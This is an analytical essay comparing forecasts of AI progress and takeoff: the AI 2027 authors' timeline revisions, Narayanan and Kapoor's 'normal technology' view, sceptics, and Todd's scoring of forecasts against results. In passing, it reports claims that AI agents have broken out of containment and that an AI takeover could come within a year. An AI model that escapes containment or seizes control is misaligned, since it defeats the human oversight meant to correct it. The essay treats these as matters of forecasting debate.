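Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates earlier, partly because they now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length required for full automation of coding from three years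 to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only slightly but felt more confident in their methods.

The largest surprise came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given it less than a 4 percent chance. They now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

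Lifland and colleagues publish their errors and have moved their dates both earlier and later, so they are not treating one scenario as inevitable. But a surprise this large is a reason to doubt their model. They kept the model, discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates also rely heavily on METR's partly redacted assessment of one company.

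### *AI as Normal Technology* and the middle ground

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They meant the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They expected AI to transform the economy and society over decades while people stayed in control. They presented this as the median outcome, gave no probabilities and declined to predict what would follow.

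In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. They argue that laws, habits and slow organisations limit deployment, and that AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. They therefore do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

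They describe their thesis as a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost tautological. But the prediction that change will take decades doesn't follow from a tautology. Someone can agree that AI has effects only when people use it and still expect most companies to adopt a new system within two years. The slow prediction needs further premises about how quickly institutions adapt and how much AI companies depend on those institutions. Those premises need evidence, as do the steps from "AI can improve AI" to extinction.

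Narayanan and Kapoor think it is surprisingly hard to find a middle position between their view and *AI 2027*. Each is a coherent worldview with its own account of how technology affects society, so combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong "wholesale". The two sides even have trouble agreeing on which questions make sense. When the *AI 2027* authors asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025. The *AI 2027* authors then asked about 2035 or 2045, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such detailed forecasts make sense only within the other worldview.

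A middle position may be easier to find than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. An AI company can let its systems run experiments tomorrow, while a drug company has to wait for clinical trials. Research could therefore accelerate sharply inside laboratories while most of the economy adapted slowly. The same account of causes would apply in both places, and the speeds would differ because the obstacles differ. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that readers can consistently accept their economic arguments without their safety arguments, so at least these two parts of their view are separable.

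They also write that the disappointing release of GPT-5 should not have won them supporters, and that a new breakthrough should not lose them any, because their timeline depends on how slowly impacts arrive. If no advance in AI could weaken their view, it would need to be testable in some other way. But they do offer tests, including some of AI's capabilities. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

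### Certainty that there will be no takeoff

Some people are as certain that there will be no takeoff as others are that there will be one. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood recalls an April 1902 newspaper interview in which the physicist Lord Kelvin said that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. The Wright brothers flew the following year, and two pilots crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919. Kelvin's mistake shows that experts can fail to imagine a solution that exists. It is weak evidence about AI, though, because people remember wrong denials and forget correct ones, such as denials that anyone could build a perpetual motion machine.

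The argument that a takeoff is impossible also starts from a fact, that AI research needs chips, electricity, experiments and human approval. The conclusion follows only if these bottlenecks are tight enough to prevent a takeoff, they will last, and AI cannot find ways around them. All three premises are empirical. Thorstad argues more carefully that the singularity hypothesis is improbable without much stronger evidence, not that it is impossible.

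In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood suggests that some critics fear death, or fear that machines will make humanity irrelevant, and so welcome any argument that AI is overhyped. He may be right about some of them, but their arguments can still be sound. Believers have motives too, such as Wulfsohn's excitement about superhuman intelligence.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who keep changing their test. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents breaking out of containment and by AI solving major mathematical problems, even the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Now that such things have happened, he says, some people claim they never doubted them and name a new feat that would change their minds.

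Anyone who names a test, sees AI pass it and remains exactly as confident as before is treating the belief as immune to evidence. But not every sceptic named the tests that AI has passed. An economist who never thought that proving theorems would transform the economy can accept AI's new proofs and still doubt that AI will transform it, provided the economist can say what evidence would remove that doubt.

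### Forecasts against results

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and "superforecasters", the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what those leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to eighteen months. His own forecasts were better than most, but several also underestimated the pace of progress.

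| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
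| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

These results are strong evidence against confident predictions of slow progress in AI's abilities, but they don't establish that a takeoff is coming. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The misses aren't independent either, because one mistake about a trend can make many forecasts wrong. Todd says a big reason for his early errors was doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. On some measures, progress was slower than expected. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 percent by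 mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but the best score was 74.5 percent.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, where the leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. But events have tested only the part of the scenario before the takeoff. A scenario in which progress continued at the same pace until 2028 and then slowed would have passed most of the same tests.

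In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main new evidence came from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. He agrees with Ord that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions or founding new fields, but thinks this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, so persistent trial and error should be more useful to the companies.

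One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that a computer can easily check a finished proof, while a company may need a large, expensive experiment to find out whether a training method works. In Epoch AI's test, two models that could run such experiments still fell far short of a method people had invented. Patel gives good reasons to take a rapid takeoff more seriously, but the analogy does not by itself justify a date for one.

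Others revised their forecasts in the same month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, though many sceptics remained. Mowshowitz presents these changes as responses to METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues and Patel also cite. If METR's estimate for Anthropic turned out to be too high, several of these forecasts would weaken together, so their agreement can make a default future seem better established than it is.

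### Reasons to concentrate on one scenario

Errors are easier to find in a detailed scenario than in a vague one. Because *AI 2027* included figures for test scores, revenue and company valuations, Lifland and Kokotajlo could show that revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted in 2025 while valuations lagged well behind. Nobody could check a forecast that AI will "transform society" in this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that working out a complete story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a good way to keep a detailed story from becoming the only one people can imagine.

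Some scenarios matter more for decisions than other, more likely ones. Suppose a planner can spend a fixed sum on one of two dangers, and the money would cut the harm from either by 5 percent. One danger has a 60 percent chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, so the money would prevent 3 units on average. The other has a 10 percent chance and would do 1,000 units of damage, so the money would prevent 5. The planner should spend the money on the less likely danger. But if nothing could reduce the harm from that danger, the money should go to the more likely one.

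Evidence can favour one scenario so strongly that giving them all equal attention would be a mistake. After METR's findings, a planner who still gave a stall in 2025 the same weight as continued progress would be ignoring the evidence. A specialist can also spend years on one scenario because other people are studying the rest. A government has to cover all of them, so it needs someone assigned to the scenarios its leaders don't expect.

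### Telling confidence from dogmatism

Someone confident in one scenario can say what would reduce their confidence, and by when. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6 percent chance. The author gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also predicted what would happen along the way. Intermediate predictions let other people discover an error before the final date and make it harder to replace a failed test with a new one.

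How a forecaster's view has changed over time is also informative. Evidence about AI has been mixed, so someone who has followed it closely for several years should have revised their forecast in both directions at some point. The *AI 2027* forecasts, for example, have moved both ways.

Another test is to ask for a plausible account of a rival scenario and let its supporters judge whether the account is fair, since nobody can fairly reject a view they cannot describe. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mostly talked past them in his reply to their essay. For example, he treated recursive self-improvement as a central disagreement, though they had barely discussed it. People can misunderstand each other in this way without being dogmatic.

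People who take their own uncertainty seriously plan for the possibility that they are wrong. Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or slow the most advanced AI work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who is 90 percent sure of either view should allow a 10 percent chance of being wrong. A supporter of a pause should say what evidence would justify ending it, and an opponent should have a plan in case AI research accelerates faster than institutions can respond.
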